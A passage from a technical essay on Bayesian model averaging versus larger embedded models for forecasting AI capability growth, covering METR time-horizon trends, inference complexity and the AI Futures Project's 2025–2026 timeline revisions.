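The parameter d is identifiable in principle but hard to estimate. Suppose the next doubling will take four months and d has been 0.92 for the past two years. A steady exponential with a doubling time of 5.1 months would have stayed within about 8 percent of the true horizon over that period, which is far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single system. Yet over the next 36 months, the horizon grows about 39,000-fold on the accelerating curve and about 120-fold on the steady one. Over the next six months, it grows 2.9-fold and 2.1-fold. This gap is wider than in the table above because the two curves here are matched over the past two years instead of starting with the same doubling time.

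With 24 systems spread evenly over the two years and a random error of about 40 percent in each horizon, the standard error on d is roughly 0.1. Suppose two forecasters have bell-shaped priors for d centred on 0.85 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the data point to 0.95. Their estimates move only to 0.87 and 0.99, so their forecasts still come almost entirely from their priors. If T stays at four months, the first forecaster's date for the tenth doubling moves from month 21 to month 23, and the second's from month 40 to month 38.

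Cutting the standard error to 0.02 would bring the two dates to months 30 and 33, but this would take about 600 systems over the same two years. A longer record would help more if d stayed constant throughout, but the bend in METR's series makes that doubtful. This model would fit two steady trends joined by a bend in 2024 as acceleration, even if doubling times were no longer shrinking.

One model could include both Moss's linear and quadratic curves, because a linear rise in ability is a quadratic rise with no curvature. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the 95 percent range for reaching a 125-year time horizon runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the linear curve and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. A model that let the curvature vary would have to spread its forecast across most of both ranges, and the prior on the curvature would largely determine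 which years got the most probability.

Weak identification also makes the parameter estimates depend on each other. In the example above, the past fits either d = 0.92 with a four-month doubling time or d = 1 with a 5.1-month one, and these imply about 15 and 7 doublings in 36 months. An analyst who estimated the two parameters separately and drew them independently in a simulation would also draw the mismatched pairs, which imply about 9 and 10 doublings. The forecast would look too certain, because half of the simulated futures would come from combinations that fit the past badly. Fitting the parameters jointly preserves their dependence.

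Models that give nearly the same estimates within the observed data can differ widely outside it, as they did for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers had data from 23 flights, none colder than 53°F, and a forecast temperature of 31°F. Draper later fitted six models of the chance that the rubber seals in a booster joint would erode at a given temperature. Five were almost identical over the observed temperatures, but at 31°F their average estimates ranged from 54 to 97 percent. The sixth, in which temperature had no effect, fitted badly and received a weight of 0.5 percent. Combining all six gave an average of 88 percent, with a 90 percent range from 33 to 100 percent, compared with 50 to 100 percent for the best-known single model. Draper reports similar results from embedding that single model in a continuous family, which added no evidence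 about cold launches.

In the discussion of Draper's paper, Michael Lavine pointed out that if the shuttle had flown thousands of times above 53°F, the analysis would have shown almost no uncertainty at 31°F either, even without a single cold launch. He noted that this happens with any model that has a fixed set of parameters. A very long record would likewise determine d almost exactly, and the forecast would then look precise only because the formula assumes that d never changes. Aart de Vos proposed letting such parameters drift at random, so that the forecast widens farther from the data. The amount of drift is one more parameter to estimate, and setting it to zero recovers the fixed trend.

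### The case for expansion and the case for a list

Gelman nonetheless prefers expansion. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, he recommends building a "supermodel that continuously expands the original options", with informative priors that pull weakly supported parameters towards simple values. In their comment on Draper's paper, he and Xiao-Li Meng also argued that the extra work of making the parameters fit together adds information, and that the analyst can then check the larger model against the data. John Pratt wrote in the same discussion that continuous expansion is "less extremist" than a discrete list, where the weight tends to concentrate on one model. Vehtari (2017) likewise ranks a "bridging model" containing the rivals above stacking.

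Gelman admits that he often doesn't follow this advice. He writes in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (2018) that an analyst sometimes has a few fitted models and wants to do something with them. He also grants that averaging or selection can beat the larger model when the analyst has to use uninformative priors. One reader of his blog raised a more technical doubt about the Richards family, a set of growth curves that includes several well-known ones at different values of a shape parameter. That parameter affects the curve so nonlinearly that merging the curves may help less than hoped.

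An extra parameter can also reduce precision. Andrew Grieve's example was a trial in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. If the first treatment has no lingering effect, the analyst can compare the treatments precisely within each patient. Once the lingering effect is a free parameter with a vague prior, the comparison depends on the much larger differences between patients. Grieve therefore preferred to keep "no lingering effect" as a separate hypothesis. Draper replied that such an abrupt change in precision might be a sign of a badly formulated problem. A prior concentrated near zero would make the change less abrupt.

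The case for a list is strongest when the rivals are distinct mechanisms. Draper himself used a list for oil prices, with scenarios that included a sudden drop in OPEC's production capacity. Suppose recent growth in AI is either a temporary burst from reinforcement learning, in which case d will be 1.15 from now on, or the result of AI speeding up its own development, in which case d will be 0.85. The tenth doubling comes in month 81 in the first case and month 21 in the second. A forecaster who fitted one value of d to the record might get a value close to 1 and forecast month 40, which neither mechanism supports.

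Averaging the two forecasts takes both dates into account, but the average does not explain how AI develops. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, observe that when two models are incompatible, it is unclear how to interpret their average physically. They add that the interpretable forecast usually predicts less well than the optimal one. Reviewers of a safety case need to know which mechanism would carry a system over the threshold, because they would look for different warning signs in each case. The developer should therefore report the separate forecasts along with any average.

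The developer can often do better by adding parameters for the mechanisms that drive growth instead of for the shape of the curve. AI might speed up research by 10 percent or by 50 percent, and spending on computing power can grow at any rate, so intermediate values of both make sense. Evidence from outside the horizon series, such as budgets and measured research speed, also bears directly on these parameters. A blockade that cut off the supply of chips would either happen or not, so it belongs in a separate scenario with its own weight. Growth within that scenario can still have continuous parameters.

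## Where a larger model becomes too costly to compute

Adding a parameter for every mechanism makes a model more realistic, but eventually nobody can use it. Analysts call such a model "too complex", which can mean that the calculation is intractable, that the data don't identify a parameter (such as the rate at which doubling times shrink), or that the model requires numbers no expert can supply.

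A faster computer helps only when the calculation takes too long. A laptop can fit a sigmoid in a moment even when the data don't determine the curve's ceiling. It can also easily store a table of 1,024 probabilities, though few experts could fill one in. A simulator with 20 well-measured inputs, however, may need no more data or expert advice and still take too long to run. If the data only weakly identify a parameter, a developer who buys more computing power will calculate the estimate more precisely, but it will still mostly reflect the prior.

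### How fast the possibilities multiply

The simplest way to do a Bayesian calculation is to try every combination of parameter values on a grid. With ten values each for the next doubling time T and the ratio d between successive doubling times, that takes 100 evaluations. With 20 parameters at ten values each, it takes 10²⁰ evaluations, which would last more than 3,000 years at a billion a second.

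The number of possible models also doubles with each component that a forecaster could include or omit, such as a slowdown in spending, a shortage of chips or AI's help with research. K such components give 2ᴷ models, and Bayesian model averaging needs a marginal likelihood for each. Twenty components give about a million models, and thirty give about a billion.

The numbers grow fastest when the forecaster is also unsure which variables affect which. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and a table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The counts of networks below come from *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

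| n | Grid points for n parameters | Models from n optional components | Networks on n variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 25 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 14 | 10¹⁴ | 16,384 | 1.4 × 10³⁶ |

These figures are for evaluating every point on the grid, which analysts rarely do. Most points fit the data very poorly, and a good sampling method spends little time on them. Still, the counts show how much computation a smaller model can save. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. A grid with ten values for each parameter has 100 million points, which a computer could evaluate in about 28 hours at a thousand points per second.

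### Numbers that no expert can supply

A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a probability table with 1,024 (2¹⁰) rows. An expert who spent five minutes on each probability would need about 85 hours to fill it, and many rows would describe combinations the expert had never considered. Jackson and colleagues list the exponential growth of these tables among the weaknesses of Bayesian networks for AI risk, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates when historical data is scarce.

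Even slow growth can cause this problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairwise correlations and a model with ten has 45. A computer can handle 45 correlations easily, but forecasters seldom have evidence for them. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But modelling such links explicitly can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

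One remedy is to replace the table with a formula. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, describe a model of a crop pest in which a clean field can catch the pest from each infected neighbour or from outside the area. If C neighbours have the pest, the chance of infection is

p = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)ᶜ

where ρ is the chance of catching it from one infected neighbour and ε is the chance of catching it from outside. The same idea would reduce the ten-parent table to 11 numbers, one for each parent and one for all other causes. The saving depends on each cause acting independently. A formula of this kind cannot represent a danger that arises only when an AI system has two abilities together, and a safety case might be mainly about such a danger.

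### Bayesian networks in the worst case

Calculating with a complete set of tables can still be hard. Exact inference in a Bayesian network means calculating the probability of one variable given the observed values of others, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard. Here, a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

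Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof works because a network can encode one of these puzzles, called satisfiability. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. In the network, a fair coin sets each variable, and a final variable is "yes" exactly when the formula holds. The chance of "yes" is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. With 30 variables and a single solution, that chance is about one in a billion, so an analyst who simulated the network would need about a billion runs to see one "yes".

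In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even an approximate answer is NP-hard to guarantee, whether it must be within a fixed number of percentage points of the true probability or within a fixed ratio of it. They also showed that randomised methods can't reliably do this quickly unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Dan Roth later showed that approximating to within a ratio is as hard as counting a puzzle's solutions, which researchers believe is much harder than finding one.

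Updating a large model on evidence can take far more compute than forecasting with it. For a forecast, the developer only has to simulate the network forward, and 2,500 runs give any probability a standard error of at most one percentage point, however many variables there are. Updating becomes difficult when the developer wants the probability given a set of test results and almost none of the simulated runs produce those results.

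These are worst-case results, so they rule out only a fast method that works for every network. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities. For each value of each variable, their condition limits the ratio between its highest and lowest probability across all combinations of the parents' values. The probabilities can be small as long as they don't vary too much. A rule that an attack succeeds only if all its steps succeed breaks this condition, because the chance of success is positive when every step succeeds and zero otherwise. Huggins concludes that near-certainties cause the difficulty, and risk models often contain many of them.

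### Treewidth

The layout of a network can also make exact inference easy. The standard method removes the variables that aren't part of the question one at a time, by summing over their values. Removing a variable creates a table that covers all its neighbours and links them to one another. The method is slow when there are many neighbours, because the table is then large.

To find a network's treewidth, the analyst first ignores the direction of the arrows and links all the parents of each variable to one another. The analyst then removes the variables one at a time. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, using the order that makes this number smallest. A chain has treewidth 1, because an analyst who starts at one end never removes a variable with more than one remaining neighbour. A ring of four variables has treewidth 2. A variable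 with ten parents gives a treewidth of at least 10, because it and its parents are all linked to one another.

Exact inference on n variables with k possible values each takes roughly n × kʷ⁺¹ steps, where w is the treewidth. That number grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with treewidth. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables with treewidth 3 takes only about 16,000 steps, although its variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Peyrard and colleagues therefore advise checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer.

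The order of removal doesn't change the answer, but it greatly affects the size of the tables needed to compute it. Suppose a developer tracks five capabilities, each either present or absent, for 36 months. The capabilities are arranged in a row, and each depends on its own state and its neighbours' states in the previous month. Working backwards month by month requires tables over six variables, with 64 entries, while working through one capability at a time requires a table over at least 37 variables, with more than 137 billion entries.

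Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, but simple rules often find a good one. One rule is to remove the variable that would create the fewest new links. Peyrard and colleagues tried such rules on problems that averaged between 183 and 917 variables, and none of the simple rules took longer than 0.37 seconds. A poor order slows the computation but does not affect the accuracy of the answer.

Sparse networks, which have few links per variable, are often but not always easy to compute. In a 50-by-50 grid of variables, none has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth is 50 and the largest table would have about 10¹⁵ entries. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) starts from a similar result for random networks. Once the number of links per variable passes a certain constant, the treewidth almost surely grows in proportion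 to the number of variables.

Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, showed that no other feature of a network's layout can guarantee fast inference when treewidth is high. Their proof relied on a standard belief about NP-hard problems and a conjecture that any network of large treewidth contains a fairly large grid. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) then proved the conjecture in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*. The result means that for any family of layouts with growing treewidth, some choice of numbers in the tables makes inference slow. Inference in a particular model may still be fast, because its tables may not contain such numbers.

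A developer can also limit treewidth when building the network. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that this reduces expressive power only slightly on real data and may improve predictions of held-out data. But choosing the best such network is NP-hard for any limit above 1, so some of the computational difficulty moves from using the model to designing it.

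### Simulators with no usable likelihood

Many forecasting models are computer programs that simulate one possible history at a time. Running one is easy, but Bayes' rule needs the likelihood, the probability that the program would produce the observed data x with given parameters θ. A run also generates hidden events z, such as the month in which each breakthrough arrives, so the likelihood is a sum over every hidden history that could have led to the data:

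p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

*The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) calls it "clearly impossible" to compute this integral explicitly for realistic simulators with many hidden variables. Even 36 months with one yes-or-no event per month allow about 69 billion histories.

Rejection sampling avoids computing the integral. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator and keeps the run only if its output matches the evidence. The kept runs are a sample from the posterior, so the share that cross a threshold estimates the chance of crossing it. The AI Futures Project filtered its model this way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), using an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Even the most aggressive forecaster's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that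 large by then.

Each further check leaves only a fraction of the remaining runs. If 4 percent of runs pass each of three independent checks, about 6 in 100,000 pass all three. A million runs would leave about 64, and if 60 percent of those crossed the threshold, the standard error on that figure would be about six percentage points. Getting 1,000 runs that pass all three would take more than 15 million runs. Real checks are rarely independent, so more runs pass them all. If half of the runs that passed one check also passed the next, 1 percent would pass all three.

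A low survival rate is also evidence about the model, because the rate estimates the model's marginal likelihood for the checks. If 1 percent of runs from the plateau model, 2 percent from the steady model and 3 percent from the accelerating model passed the same check, the developer could use those rates to update the weights in the running example. The new weights would reflect only the evidence in that check.

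With continuous data, a run's output essentially never matches the evidence exactly, so the analyst accepts any run whose output is within some tolerance of it. *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (2016) explains that the accepted runs then come from an approximate posterior, which assumes only that the data lay within the tolerance. A tighter tolerance brings the approximation closer to the true posterior but rejects more runs.

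The number of quantities to match matters even more. If a run has a one-in-ten chance of matching each quantity independently, one run in a thousand matches three quantities, but only one in ten billion matches ten. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (Lueckmann and Boelts, 2021) reports that the number of simulations needed grows exponentially as the size of the data grows linearly. Analysts therefore usually match a few summary figures instead of the full record, which loses information. For example, a forecaster who matched only METR's latest time horizon and the average doubling time since 2019 could not tell a steady trend from one whose growth rate changed in 2024.

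### Separated peaks and models of different sizes

When the likelihood is computable, analysts usually explore the parameters with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The method starts at one set of parameter values and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a move to a more probable point, and accepts a move to a less probable one with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Because the method uses only ratios, it doesn't require the marginal likelihood. Model weights do, so an analyst can often fit several models easily but still struggle to calculate their weights.

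The method can fail if the posterior has separate peaks. Suppose the posterior for d has peaks at 0.85 and 1.15, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. Halfway between them, the posterior is less than a hundred-thousandth as high as at either peak. A sampler that takes small steps could stay at one peak for a very long time and appear to have finished. Starting several samplers in different places would reveal both peaks, but the share that ended up at each would depend on where they started, not on how probable each peak was.

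A reply in *Does it make sense to apply regularization simultaneously with model averaging?*, a forum thread for users of the statistical program Stan, gives the same warning about embedding. The writer calls a model that spans all the candidates the "gold standard" but adds that it might have "a terrible geometry" that makes sampling difficult. Long curved ridges make sampling difficult, as do separate peaks. In the previous section's example, the same record fitted either d = 0.92 with a next doubling time of four months or d = 1 with 5.1 months. A sampler that changes one of these parameters at a time has to move in small steps along the ridge between the two fits.

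Comparing models with different numbers of parameters adds another complication, because a small change cannot turn a one-parameter model into a two-parameter one. Peter Green's reversible jump method, published in 1995, allows moves between them. To move from the steady exponential (S), which has only T, to the accelerating model (A), the sampler draws a value of d from a chosen distribution q. If it keeps T the same, both models have the same prior for T, and it tries moves in either direction equally often, it accepts the move with probability

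min(1, [P(A) p(d) p(D | T, d)] / [P(S) q(d) p(D | T)])

where P(A) and P(S) are the models' prior weights, p(d) is the prior for d and D is the data. The share of time the sampler spends in each model then estimates that model's posterior weight. It can also search a list of 2ᴷ models without calculating a marginal likelihood for each.

The hard part is designing moves that the sampler will accept. A steady trend with a doubling time T of 5.1 months might fit the record well, but adding d = 0.92 while keeping T at 5.1 gives a curve that fits badly. A better move would also shorten T, which requires correcting the formula to account for how the move stretches or compresses the parameter space. If the sampler rejects nearly every move between models, the estimated weights will depend on the few that happen to be accepted.

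### Every computable hypothesis

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff took the idea of a larger model to its limit with a mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To forecast, the mixture discards the programs that disagree with the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. If any computable process generates the data, the expected sum of the mixture's squared prediction errors is finite, even over an endless sequence. A forecaster using the mixture would need a separate catch-all hypothesis only for processes that no program can reproduce.

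Nobody can compute this mixture. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. An analyst can keep running more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that reproduces the data. The total approaches the right value from below, but the analyst can never know how close it is, because a program that has run for years without output might still reproduce the data.

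Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits to try. The limits also once again exclude some hypotheses. The starting weights still depend on a human choice of programming language, because a hypothesis can be short in one language and long in another. A difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. This hardly matters with a long enough record, but a record of a couple of dozen AI systems might be too short.

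### Ways round the cost

Variational methods replace the true posterior with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions, usually with a treewidth of 0, 1 or 2. Peyrard and colleagues describe the result as "an exact answer to an approximate problem", whereas sampling gives an approximate answer to the exact problem. They find that variational approximations can be accurate while taking much less time than sampling.

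These approximations lose information about how variables depend on each other. The simplest version treats all the parameters as independent. If two parameters have a bell-shaped posterior with a correlation of 0.9, that version makes the range for each one less than half as wide as it should be. If the posterior has two separate peaks, it often captures only one. Both errors make the forecast overconfident, which is more dangerous in a safety case than underconfidence.

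Sequential Monte Carlo applies the evidence in stages. If 4 percent of runs pass each of three checks, the analyst could start with 25,000 runs, keep the 1,000 or so that pass the first check and make 25 slightly altered copies of each. Repeating this for the other two checks takes about 75,000 runs instead of more than 15 million, though retesting the altered copies against earlier checks adds to the total. But this method reduces the variety of the runs. The final 1,000 may descend from only a few of the originals, and a kind of future that failed the first check by chance may be gone by the third.

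An emulator is a fast statistical model trained to imitate a slow simulator. If one run of the simulator takes an hour, 15 million runs would take one machine about 1,700 years. Running it 2,000 times to train an emulator would take 100 machines less than a day, and the emulator could then approximate each further run almost instantly. More recent methods train neural networks to estimate the likelihood or the posterior directly, and Cranmer and colleagues note that some of them can be reused for new data without running the simulator again.

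An emulator is least reliable where it has the fewest training examples. If 1 percent of runs cross a threshold, 2,000 training runs contain only about 20 crossings, which is little data for learning what separates them from the rest. The analyst can concentrate further runs near the threshold, which helps if the emulator's estimate of its location is roughly right. A developer should also check some of the emulator's predictions against fresh runs of the full simulator.

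Another option is to fit the parts of the model separately. METR does this with its success curves and trend line, whereas Moss's item response model fits everything together. Separate fitting takes less computation and prevents a bad trend model from distorting the measurements. But the trend can't help correct a noisy measurement, so a horizon that looks implausibly high beside those of similar systems is not adjusted. The forecast will also be too narrow if the analyst fits the trend only to the best estimate of each horizon. Refitting the trend to many random draws from each horizon's range of uncertainty fixes this with little extra computation.

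The remaining option is to go back to a short list of weighted models. Three simulators with seven parameters each need 3 × 10⁷ grid points in total, compared with 10²⁰ for a single simulator with 20 parameters. Forecasters can also use a list for just one part of a large model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each weighted three ways of estimating how much effective compute would automate coding, and did not split the rest of their simulator into alternatives.

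A list of separate models omits the cases between them and any interaction between mechanisms in different models. If one model covers AI speeding up research and another covers a chip shortage, the list has no forecast for both happening together. A list also brings back the problems with duplicates, vague priors and missing models. A developer who chooses a list to save computing should say so in the safety case, because reviewers might otherwise assume the developer had judged the cases between the models to be unlikely.

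## Both methods applied to one forecast, from AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has used both methods on the same forecast. In April 2025 it put weights on three growth curves, and in December it replaced them with a larger model. During 2026 it added weighted alternatives inside that model, then used new evidence to filter its simulations. The milestones haven't arrived, so nobody can score the dates yet. But the group published its reasons for each revision, so readers can compare the effect of the weights with the effects of missing mechanisms and ordinary mistakes.

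### Three growth curves with fixed weights

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might advance from 2025 to the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A supporting forecast estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

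The forecasters used two methods. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough. The other estimated when AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to progress from those tasks to real work at a leading company.

For the horizon trend, the forecasters put 45 percent probability on accelerating growth, 45 percent on a steady exponential and 10 percent on slowing growth. In the accelerating case, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The forecasters combined the three cases in a linear pool, with weights set by judgement.

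In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the accelerating curve gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the steady one gave September 2028, with the other parameters at their medians. The full set of simulations, run with forecaster Eli Lifland's parameter ranges, had a median of August 2027. The RE-Bench method had a median of December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected unknown errors to make the model's forecasts too early. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028.

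### Corrections larger than the gap between the curves

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique, arguing that the model gave the accelerating curve too much weight and that many other curves fit the same horizon data and lead to very different futures. When run backwards, the model also implied implausible past speed-ups from AI and didn't reproduce the horizons METR had measured. titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that lacked strong conceptual justification or empirical validation.

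The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, accepts part of this. A bug had distorted AI's contribution to research in the years before the superhuman coder, which largely caused the poor backward runs. Fixing it moved the median by nine months. Together, all the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

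The corrections moved the date by 27 months, whereas shifting all the weight from either the accelerating or the steady curve to the other would have moved it by 20.

The forecasters still defended publishing the model, arguing that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. They had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and they advised readers to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast meant to inform people's plans, but a safety case needs a stronger one because a developer uses it to justify a particular action.

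### A weight of 45 percent or 5 percent

The forecasters moved further from titotal's position on the accelerating curve, deciding that it should have had more than 45 percent of the weight. One reason was METR's argument that a system better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon. The forecasters also argued that going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should take less progress than going from one minute to two. Very long tasks all depend on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that improves at some of these tasks should improve at most of them.

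The argument from infinity depends on what counts as success. METR grades an AI system on the share of tasks it completes, not on whether it beats people at them. A system better than any person could still fail many century-long projects and so have a finite horizon. This doubt already appears in the original forecast.

Hilton, a researcher at the AI safety group ARC, wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5 percent probability on an accelerating fit to METR's 50 percent horizons. He also doubted that general planning skills let people do projects of any length. But his scepticism applied to acceleration without feedback from AI speeding up AI research.

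One of the forecasters replied that they mostly agreed that the past data give little support for acceleration, and that the weight on it came from the conceptual arguments. So the gap between 45 percent and 5 percent is mostly a disagreement about priors, and further fits to the same horizons would not close it. Moss's four curves had nearly tied on METR's data, which supports Hilton's view that the data give no reason for a high weight. But the near-tie doesn't justify lowering the weight to 5 percent either. Doing that requires a prior in favour of simpler curves or a convincing rebuttal of the argument from general skills.

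### A larger model with feedback

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 separates the two sources of acceleration that the old list had partly combined. It starts from projected growth in a leading company's computing power and staff, converts these into software progress, and multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. It then uses METR's trend to find the time horizon for that much effective compute. When the horizon reaches a required length, the company has an automated coder, meaning it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

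In the model, AI takes over a growing share of the coding, which speeds up software progress and brings the next increase in effective compute sooner. The model treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, as a separate ability. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when its AI can do all the coding and matches the best human researcher's taste.

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter version, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), puts the feedback in one equation:

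S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it rises, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Kwa's range for α is about 0.1 to 0.35. If α is 0.2, doubling the labour raises research output by only 15 percent, because researchers still need computing power for their experiments.

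One of the full model's 33 parameters sets how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before. It corresponds to d in the toy growth model, where lowering d from 1 to 0.95 brings the end of the 14th doubling forward from month 56 to month 41. In Kwa's test, changing this parameter moved the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

The effect depends on the other settings. When Kokotajlo switched to steady growth and kept his other estimates, the date moved five years later, to 2034. With steady growth and a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the date was 2030. He also noted that the required horizon might have to change with the growth curve, since nobody knew whether an automated coder needs an 80 percent horizon of one month or 100 years. Those requirements are about ten doublings apart,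 or more than three years at four months per doubling.

Embedding therefore moved the unresolved argument over acceleration from one weight to the prior for one parameter. But the model could now represent mild acceleration as well as none, and a forecaster who agreed with Hilton could set this parameter to steady growth and still allow AI research to speed itself up.

The larger model also changed the forecast for reasons unrelated to that parameter. With Lifland's median estimates, it gave a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. The AI Futures Project breaks the shift down roughly as follows:

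| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Updated parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments now need computing power | 1 year |

The top row includes an assumption that the forecasters hadn't noticed making. In the old model, software improvements never got harder to find, so permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the rate of progress. All three growth curves shared that assumption, so no choice of weights could have revealed it. The forecasters found it when they had to write down how research effort turns into progress. They also reported that changes to the model had moved their views more than new evidence had.

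Lifland and Kokotajlo each adjusted the new model's forecast. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for possible shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but assigned more probability to both early and late dates.

New evidence soon led Kokotajlo to move his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland to move his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Both had put the present doubling time at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. He also reduced the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so that system shortened his forecast through both its measured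 horizon and the lower requirement.

### Coding uplift and revenue as rival anchors

By August 2026 the forecasters considered the time horizon too weak to rely on alone. They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people still disagreed strongly about acceleration. They kept the simulator but added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute it would take to automate coding.

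Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

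This forecast is less sensitive to its uncertain inputs than the one based on time horizons, which varied by two decades in Kwa's test of the horizon parameter. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Starting from a present uplift of 1.04 would add almost two years. Kokotajlo treated that figure, the low end of the results from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. An internal survey at Anthropic had given an average of 4, though the forecasters thought employees probably overestimate their uplift.

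The third anchor was the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extended that relationship to the revenue they expected an automated coder to bring. They acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. According to the AI Futures Project, the three anchors produced surprisingly similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

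The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The three anchors share a simulator, including its projections of computing power and its account of how AI speeds up research, so an error there would move all three dates together. The same person also guessed the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without realising it.

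Kokotajlo also checked the whole forecast more simply, by comparing real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. In the scenario, coding is automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 75 percent of that pace, it would take 28 months, until mid-2027.

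Assuming companies go as fast as they technically can, the final August medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They span more than two years, though all three forecasters used the same simulator. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent, in effect allowing for what the model left out.

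### A speed-up with a probability under 4 percent

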